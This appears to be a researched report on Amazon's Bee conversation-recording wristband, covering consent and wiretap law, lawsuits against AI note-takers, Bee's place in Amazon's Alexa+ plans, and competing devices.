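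Suppose Maya wears a Frontier to dinner with three friends at a house in Sacramento, and one of them, Tom, says he is applying for other jobs. Maya is part of the conversation, so her own consent is enough under federal law, but not under California law. Tom is in a private house and never agreed to anything, so Maya has probably broken California law if what the Frontier does counts as recording or eavesdropping. A light on her wrist is a poor defence, because Tom can't agree to something he doesn't know about. There would be no problem if she had asked at the start and everyone had said yes.

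Maya would have a better argument in a restaurant, where waiters and people at the next table can overhear. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which advises journalists, says the law excludes conversations in public places.

If the same dinner took place at a house in Texas, where one person's consent is enough, Maya could lawfully keep a transcript of the whole evening without telling anybody, though Tom would have just as much to lose if his employer found out.

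Even in Texas, Maya's consent covers only conversations she is part of. If she leaves the Frontier on the kitchen counter while she takes a call in the garden, and Tom tells the other two about his job search, nobody in that conversation has consented to being recorded. Federal law punishes only intentional interception, so she probably would not be committing a crime if she forgot the device there, but she might be if she left it on purpose.

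*Entrepreneur* counted eleven states, including Florida, that require everyone's consent to record a conversation. Sutin had named Texas and Florida as Bee's biggest markets, and Texas requires only one participant's consent, so the rules differed among many of Bee's early customers.

### Is a transcript a recording?

Bee turns speech into text and deletes the audio, but the deletion makes little difference under federal law. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describe interception as the "aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication through a device, and "contents" includes any information about its substance or meaning. The line "Tom is looking for a new job" easily qualifies as contents. In Texas, Maya's consent protects her whether or not Bee keeps the audio.

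California's wording leaves more room for argument. Maya's lawyer could say that a device which keeps no sound is not a recording device, and that she can't eavesdrop on a conversation she is having. Tom's lawyer could reply that a word-for-word transcript is a record in any ordinary sense, and that the system had to capture his voice, however briefly, to write it down. Tom's argument seems stronger, because people who dislike being taped mostly worry that somebody will keep and repeat their words, and a transcript makes that easier than audio does. But the question appears to be open for a device like Bee.

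Amazon's language would not help Maya, because in a single sentence of its October announcement Amazon says that Bee never stores audio and also refers to the moment "a recording is started".

Eclipse users also face section 632.7 of the California code. The lawyers Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that it prohibits recording certain mobile and cordless calls without everyone's consent. Unlike section 632, it is not limited to confidential conversations.

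### What the lawsuits are about

The important cases so far are against companies whose software takes notes or handles calls, and none of those described here is against Bee. Much of the argument is about whether the company only supplies a tool that the customer uses, as the maker of a tape recorder does, or is a third party listening in for its own benefit.

*Ambriz v. Google*, a case over Google's call-centre AI, made that standard easier for plaintiffs to meet. The software talks to a business's callers or assists its human agents, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). Google argued that it did not train its models on the calls unless the business agreed. The court let the case continue in February 2025 because Google allegedly had the "capability" to use the data, whether or not it did so (Goodwin, 2025). That August,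 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let a similar claim proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI takes restaurant orders by phone. Courts are split on the capability test, but another court adopted it in a case against the call-analysis company Invoca (Holland & Knight, 2026).

The two note-taking cases are closer to Bee.

| | Otter | Granola | Bee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens to | Online meetings | Online meetings | Conversations in person, and calls |
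| What others can notice | A bot that joins the meeting | Nothing, unless the user turns on a notice | A small light |
| Audio | Plaintiffs say Otter records it | Granola says it saves none | Amazon says it stores none |
| Training AI on conversations | Plaintiffs say Otter does | On some plans, unless the user opts out | Pioneer's product page promises not to |

*Brewer v. Otter.ai* began with a *Class Action Complaint* (2025) about Otter's real-time transcription of meetings on Zoom and similar services. The court later combined it with three other suits. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main federal, California and Illinois claims to proceed and dismissed the computer-hacking claims, but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai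 Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) adds that several plaintiffs had failed to show they could expect privacy.

Otter argued that it only follows its customer's instructions. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the judge rejected this argument at this stage because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own AI. The ruling lets the plaintiffs try to prove those claims but doesn't establish that Otter broke the law.

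Granola's product resembles Bee more than Otter's does, because it takes notes without joining the meeting and, according to Granola, keeps no audio. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) quotes Granola's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola leaves customers to work out what notice the law requires. Amazon's prompt is better, but it still leaves the customer to ask for consent. The plaintiffs sued Granola only in July 2026, and a ruling in that case could matter more to Bee than the one on Otter.

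Bee's encryption might also be its best legal defence. If Amazon can't read the transcripts, it looks much more like the maker of a tape recorder than Otter does. A plaintiff could answer that Amazon could change the software, but a stronger answer is that Bee can connect to Amazon's shop. If Maya has turned that connection on and Tom mentions that he is out of dish soap, Amazon may use Tom's words to sell something, and it would be hard to call that merely taking notes for Maya.

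Companies have also won some of these cases, at least for now. In January 2026 a court in Illinois dismissed a federal claim over AI analysis of calls to a dental company. JD Supra's *When AI Answers the Phone* explains that the analysis was a core part of the phone provider's service and fell under an exception for the "ordinary course of business". The plaintiff has since filed a new version of the claim. The exception would probably help Amazon less at Maya's dinner, because it applies to providers of communication services and nobody at the table is using one to talk.

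Secrecy can also protect a company. Bleicher and Landis report that in July 2026 a court dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs couldn't identify any personal information that Gemini had accessed. The plaintiffs have amended their complaint. Tom would have the same difficulty if he never learned that the Frontier was on.

### Voiceprints in Illinois

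Speaker labelling creates a separate risk. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint, a voice measurement that can identify the speaker. Fireflies, another AI note-taker, faces suits there over its speaker recognition. The Illinois claim against Otter is among those that survived. A similar case against Meta is about whether the company obtained a woman's recordings in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

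This may be the closest match to what Bee does, since its speaker labelling turns voices into numbers and can identify people who never trained the app. A court would still have to decide whether those numbers are a voiceprint and whether Amazon has collected them, given that it can't decrypt them. If the answer to both is yes, a nod from someone at dinner wouldn't be enough, because consent would have to be in writing.

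### Who needs a record

The case for the device is strongest for people who can't rely on their own memory. The stroke survivors who wrote to Bee and the customers quoted on its website say it helps them, but all of these accounts came through the company. There seems to be no independent study of Bee's effect on people with hearing loss or ADHD. The benefit is still easy to believe, because someone who forgets what a doctor said ten minutes ago can clearly use a written account.

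People with hearing loss need the words they miss during the conversation, and live captions could provide them without keeping anything afterwards. People with ADHD or a brain injury need a lasting record, which is what bystanders have most reason to object to. Bee's mistakes also matter more to these users, because they may not be able to check the app's strange stories against their own memory, as Song could.

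The law makes some exceptions for disability, but they probably don't cover Bee. Federal law exempts a hearing aid "or similar device" that corrects poor hearing "to not better than normal", and California also has an exception for hearing aids, according to Legalfina. Bee's searchable transcripts go well beyond normal hearing. Someone in California who uses Bee because of a stroke therefore probably needs the same permission to record as any other user.

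## Where Bee fits in Amazon's plans for AI devices, 2025 to 2026

Amazon's main AI product for consumers is Alexa+, which it began rolling out in March 2025, and Bee is a small addition to it. Amazon first publicly showed an earlier attempt at a more conversational Alexa, called Let's Chat, in September 2023 but never fully released it. Rausch told GeekWire that working on Let's Chat had shown the team how much effort Alexa+ would need.

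Alexa+ can run on devices people already have at home, while most new AI gadgets start with no users. GeekWire reported in January 2026 that there were more than 600 million Alexa devices. Rausch told TechCrunch that month that 97% of the devices Amazon had shipped could run Alexa+. That seems plausible, because Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), that Alexa+ worked on some devices more than five years old. Amazon charged $20 a month for it at the time, or nothing for members of Prime, its paid delivery and video service.

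Far fewer people were using the new Alexa. In January 2026, Amazon gave a figure of "tens of millions" of customers. By 28 October, Amazon (2026) was counting "hundreds of millions" who used "the new Alexa experiences", a vaguer phrase that could include people who have tried a single new feature. Much of the increase probably came from moving existing customers to the new version, since hundreds of millions already used the old Alexa.

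In 2026 Amazon also brought Alexa+ to places where it had no speaker of its own. At CES in January it launched Alexa.com, which lets people use the assistant in a web browser, and released a phone app built around chatting with it. Amazon (2026) listed several new partners. Samsung was adding Alexa+ to its televisions, BMW to some of its cars and Bosch to a range of coffee makers, while Oura, which makes health-tracking rings, was giving some customers early access to a connection with Alexa+.

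Amazon calls its AI devices "ambient AI", which it defined at CES as products that are there when people need them and "disappear into the background" when they don't. The term is too broad to be very informative. Amazon used it in January for a Ring camera that notices something its owner missed, and in October for Bee's two new devices. Of these products, Bee probably fits the description best, because a Frontier can follow a conversation without a wake word, while an Echo waits for one.

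### From silence to a connection

Amazon was interested in wrist-worn devices before it bought Bee. In March 2025, four months before the deal, Panay hinted to Bloomberg that Alexa+ might come to glasses and "wrist-worn devices", according to TechRadar's *Amazon's Panos Panay teases future Alexa+ devices from speakers to possible wearables*.

That autumn Amazon held a launch event in New York for new Echo speakers, Kindles and other devices, and did not mention its plans for Bee. Bloomberg reported the same week that Amazon aimed to update the wristband eventually and tie it into Alexa+. In December an interviewer asked Panay whether Amazon would release wearables to compete with OpenAI. Panay pointed to Amazon's existing products, including the newly acquired wristband, and added, "I think you're going to want your assistant with you everywhere you go." He would not discuss what was coming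 next (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Amazon’s Alexa chief predicts an end to doom scrolling*).

In January 2026 Amazon again declined to tell GeekWire whether it would connect Bee to Alexa. Nine months later it announced both the connection and new hardware, so Bloomberg's report was right on both points. Amazon had probably stayed silent because the work wasn't finished, and its silence is only weak evidence that it had doubts about Bee.

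Bee and Alexa are still only loosely connected. Bee has its own app and subscription, and it has kept its own name in a month when Amazon was putting the Alexa name on other products. Low (2026), in *Amazon's Panos Panay teases more Alexa-branded devices and a new design language*, reported on 8 October that more Alexa-branded products were coming, including a tablet and a digital photo frame. Amazon may want to preserve a brand that some customers already like, as it did with Ring. It may also want to keep Alexa separate from a device that listens all day, in case people object to the device.

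### What became of the "personal mobile devices"

Rausch told GeekWire in January that Amazon would make a big push in 2026 to take Alexa+ further beyond the home, and hinted at new "personal mobile devices" that would let customers bring it with them through the day. *Everything Amazon announced in October 2026* (Holt, 2026) reports that Amazon introduced products every week that month.

On 8 October 2026, Amazon announced Alexa tablets in three sizes, starting at $229, with Alexa+ built in and access to the apps in Google's Play Store (Keith, 2026, *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*). Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse followed a week later. On 28 October, Amazon introduced five more Alexa products, all for the home, including a $99.99 Echo Dot and a bedside clock.

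None of these quite matches what Rausch described. Few people carry a tablet to the shops, and although people do wear a Frontier there, it has no speaker for Alexa to answer through, so they still need a phone or some other device to talk to Alexa while they're out. Amazon doesn't seem to have put a new pocket-sized Alexa device for consumers on sale by early December.

Amazon has smart glasses in use, but for its delivery drivers. Garland (2026), in *Amazon deploys thousands of smart glasses to delivery drivers*, reported in November that they show directions and drop-off instructions in the driver's field of view. Amazon could use what it learns from them in a consumer version, but drivers wear them for work, so their use doesn't show whether consumers would choose them over ordinary glasses.

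Everything else comes from reports that Amazon has not confirmed. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that it was working on earbuds and smart glasses that use Alexa. *Amazon plant einen neuen Alexa-Roboter* (mobiFlip, November 2026) cites a CNBC report that Amazon had set up a new team for home robots and was still hiring, so any product is probably years away.

The most detailed of these reports, Reuters' *Exclusive-Amazon plans smartphone comeback more than a decade after Fire Phone flop* (2026), cites four people familiar with the matter who said Amazon was developing a phone under the name Transformer. They described it as a way to reach customers throughout the day. The group developing it, ZeroOne, was set up to invent "breakthrough" gadgets and is led by J Allard, who worked on the Xbox at Microsoft. The team had considered a normal smartphone and a simpler handset that people could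 carry as a second phone. The sources warned that Amazon might still cancel the project.

When the Financial Times asked about the reported phone in May, Panay said that a new smartphone was "just not the goal" (Ars Technica, *Amazon devices chief says a new smartphone is “just not the goal”*, 2026). But he did not deny the report outright. Preston (2026), in *Amazon’s Panos Panay addresses new Fire phone rumors*, quotes him as saying that a flat no would be "accurate" but also "misleading". Panay added that Amazon was working on "a whole new set of form factors", meaning new shapes and kinds of device. His answer most likely means that Amazon was building something that does some of what a phone does and had not decided what to call it. No phone had appeared by mid-October, when Boxall (2026), in *The new Alexa Tablets prove it's time for Amazon to make another*, argued that Amazon should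 try again.

Amazon might hesitate to make another phone because its last one failed. It launched the Fire Phone in 2014 at $649 without a contract, cut the price to $159, took a $170 million charge for unsold stock, and cancelled the phone after 14 months. The phone lacked many popular apps. Colin Sebastian, an analyst at the financial firm R.W. Baird, told Reuters that Amazon would have to give people "a compelling reason to switch phones".

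Amazon can sell Bee to people who would never give up their iPhones. They can attach a $99.99 Eclipse to the back of the phone and use it on calls, so Amazon doesn't have to sell them a phone of its own. However, Bee relies on Apple and Google to let its app keep running in the background, which an Amazon phone would not.

### Reach outside the home

The reason Amazon's executives have given by far the most often for wanting devices like Bee is that people should have the company's assistant with them outside the home. Panay said at Fortune's December event that Amazon needed products "in their pockets, on their bodies, in their homes". Rausch's plan for 2026 was similar, and Zollo has described Bee's future at Amazon as AI that helps people "across every surface throughout your day".

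Panay also told a story about a family argument over where to eat. Instead of looking at their phones, they asked Alexa, which retrieved a conversation from months earlier about a restaurant they had wanted to try. An Echo can do this only if somebody discussed the restaurant with Alexa. If a colleague had recommended it to one of them at work, Alexa would have no record of it unless that person was wearing a Bee and had connected the two services. The strongest argument for Bee's place in the range is that it can give Alexa access to such conversations, which the October connection makes possible.

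The connection mostly works in one direction, though. Bee gives Alexa a record of what people said outside the home, but it does not make Alexa itself available there. Amazon's phone app, its partners' cars and the earbuds it is reportedly developing all seem better suited to providing a voice assistant on the move, although they lack Bee's memory of conversations.

Few people have used Bee's October connection to Alexa+ so far, because it is less than two months old and available only to Bee Pro subscribers. Reach is still the best-supported explanation for keeping Bee, because it fits both the executives' statements since the deal and the Alexa+ connection.

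### Subscription income

Panay has a financial reason to like subscriptions. The devices division was still losing money overall in October 2025, although he told Bloomberg that some product lines were profitable and others were moving toward profitability. "Our job is to make devices the next big business at Amazon," he said. Jassy had been cutting costs across the unit, and Amazon had closed Halo during an earlier round of cuts.

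Amazon's pricing gives this explanation some support. Prime members get Alexa+ free, but Bee's app and Alexa+ connections need a separate subscription (Levytam, 2026, *Amazon Unveils Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse AI Devices Starting at $74.99*). A Prime member must therefore pay for Bee Pro before Alexa can read out a Bee to-do list. Amazon could have included Bee in Prime to attract more users, as it did with Alexa+, but it chose to charge for it.

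But the sums are tiny for a company of this size. Amazon (2026) reported sales of $201.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A million subscribers to the $99.99 yearly plan would be a remarkable success for a device like this, but they would bring in about $100 million a year, the amount Amazon sells in a little over an hour.

Subscriptions matter more to Bee than to Amazon. The team had eight people when it joined Amazon and has probably grown since, but a small group doesn't need a million subscribers to cover its costs. About 30,000 people on the yearly plan would bring in $3 million a year. That income wouldn't be a reason to buy Bee, but it could make the product harder to cancel the next time Jassy looks for savings.

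Outsiders can't tell how close Bee is to any of these numbers because Amazon does not seem to have published any sales, user or revenue figures for it. In the third-quarter results, Jassy named some of the company's newer businesses, including groceries, pharmacy, the Leo satellite internet service and Zoox, which makes self-driving taxis, but not Bee. The omission is unsurprising, since the quarter ended two weeks before Frontier went on sale. The results for the last quarter of 2026 will be the first to include Frontier's sales, but Amazon may well not report them separately.

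### Shopping

Amazon's critics find it easiest to believe that the company wants to hear what people need to buy, and its history gives them some reason to. A wristband that records its wearer's need for dish soap looks normal beside Amazon's other products. The Fire Phone could recognise a product through its camera and put it in the owner's Amazon basket. Reuters' sources said the new phone would make it easier than ever to buy from Amazon. One of October's speakers, the $249.99 Echo Studio with Home Camera, can recognise a box of cereal and help its owner reorder it.

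Amazon has also reported an encouraging result for Alexa+, saying at CES that people using it were making three times more purchases. However, the company gave no starting figure, so the number of purchases may still be small. The customers who joined the early access programme may also have been keener on Alexa than most.

Even so, shopping was probably not Amazon's main reason for keeping Bee. The shop connection is off by default, and only Bee Pro subscribers, who pay $11.99 a month, can turn it on. If Amazon mainly wanted to know what people were running out of, it would do better to include the connection free with every Frontier, or to offer a cheaper device to customers who turned it on.

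The executives quoted here have talked about assistance and convenience, not sales. This is weak evidence of Amazon's aims, because few executives would tell customers that a listening device is meant to sell them things. Amazon's restrictions on the feature are stronger evidence, and they suggest that it is a useful extra whose value Amazon wants to test. If the test goes well, Amazon could easily make the feature free.

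The connection also puts customers' trust at risk, and losing that trust in a scandal would hurt Amazon more than extra sales of items like dish soap would help it. When a member of Fortune's audience asked about the dangers of putting listening devices in homes, Panay called security "a contract with our customers" and said that Amazon would lose them if it broke that contract. A customer embarrassed by a shopping suggestion may feel that Amazon has broken it, even if they ticked the consent boxes in October.

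### The competition

Bee costs less than the most similar recorders. Several of its larger potential rivals were still developing their devices as of the latest reports.

| Product | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bee Frontier wristband | $74.99 | On sale since October 2026 |
| Plaud Note, a card for the back of a phone | $159 in January 2026 | On sale in January 2026 |
| Plaud NotePin S, a clip-on recorder | $179 in January 2026 | Launched at CES 2026 |
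| Limitless pendant | $99 at launch in 2024 | Sales ended after Meta bought the company in December 2025 |
| OpenAI's device with Jony Ive | Not announced | In development; possibly a smart speaker |
| Apple's smart glasses | Not announced | In development; possibly late 2027 |
| Google's AI glasses | Not given | In development in March 2026 |

Plaud, which specialises in AI recorders, had the idea behind Eclipse first. Its Note is a card that attaches magnetically to a phone and records calls by sensing the phone's vibrations. Eclipse may use a similar method.

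Plaud and Bee charge in different ways. In early 2026 Plaud's free plan included 300 minutes of transcription a month. Its Pro plan included 1,200 minutes a month and cost $99.99 a year, the same as Bee Pro. Those 20 hours a month are plenty for meetings, but Korshakov's figures imply that a typical Bee wearer produces a little over two hours of speech a day, and the Plaud plan would cover only about a third of that.

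Plaud also keeps the audio, so it is better for anyone who has to quote people exactly. Bee is cheaper to buy and better suited to remarks that nobody planned to record.

Limitless's pendant was more like Frontier, since people wore it all day. On 5 December 2025, Limitless announced that it was joining Meta. It stopped selling the pendant and promised existing owners at least another year of support, a period that ended in December 2026. Pioneer owners have fared much better so far. After buying Bee, Amazon kept selling the wristband, added features and let early buyers keep the existing features for free.

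The comparison also suggests that the two buyers wanted different things. Meta already sold camera glasses and seems to have had little use for a separate microphone, so it probably wanted the team and its software. Amazon had no similar product after Halo, so it had more reason to keep Bee's device.

OpenAI is harder to assess because it has said little. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the company was working on several prototypes with Ive. In May, Cristiano Amon, chief executive of the chipmaker Qualcomm, spoke of "secret form factors" and of working with "pretty much all" the big AI companies. Roytburg (2026), in *Qualcomm’s CEO is working with ‘pretty much all’ major AI players on*, reported that Qualcomm was a supplier for OpenAI's first push into hardware. By August, the first product looked likely to be a smart speaker, according to O'Boyle (2026), in *Sir Jony Ive's first OpenAI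 product to be an... Amazon Echo Dot?*. If so, OpenAI would compete with Amazon's Echo speakers long before it competed with Bee.

Apple and Google are in a stronger position than any of these companies because they control the software on the phones that Bee depends on. Both were developing AI glasses in March, Reuters reported. Apple's may not arrive until late 2027 because the company is still working out how to include cameras without compromising privacy, according to *Apple’s smart glasses are running late because they don’t want to stir* (Mangalam, 2026). Bee's founders dropped their camera partly because of privacy.

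An all-day conversation record from Apple on the Apple Watch might be a bigger threat to Bee than either company's glasses. Apple's microphone rules make it hard for Bee to offer this on the watch. If Apple offered it, many people would have no reason to buy a second wristband, but the watch's battery would be a serious obstacle.

Software agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots already compete with Bee for jobs like sending email, and they need no new hardware.
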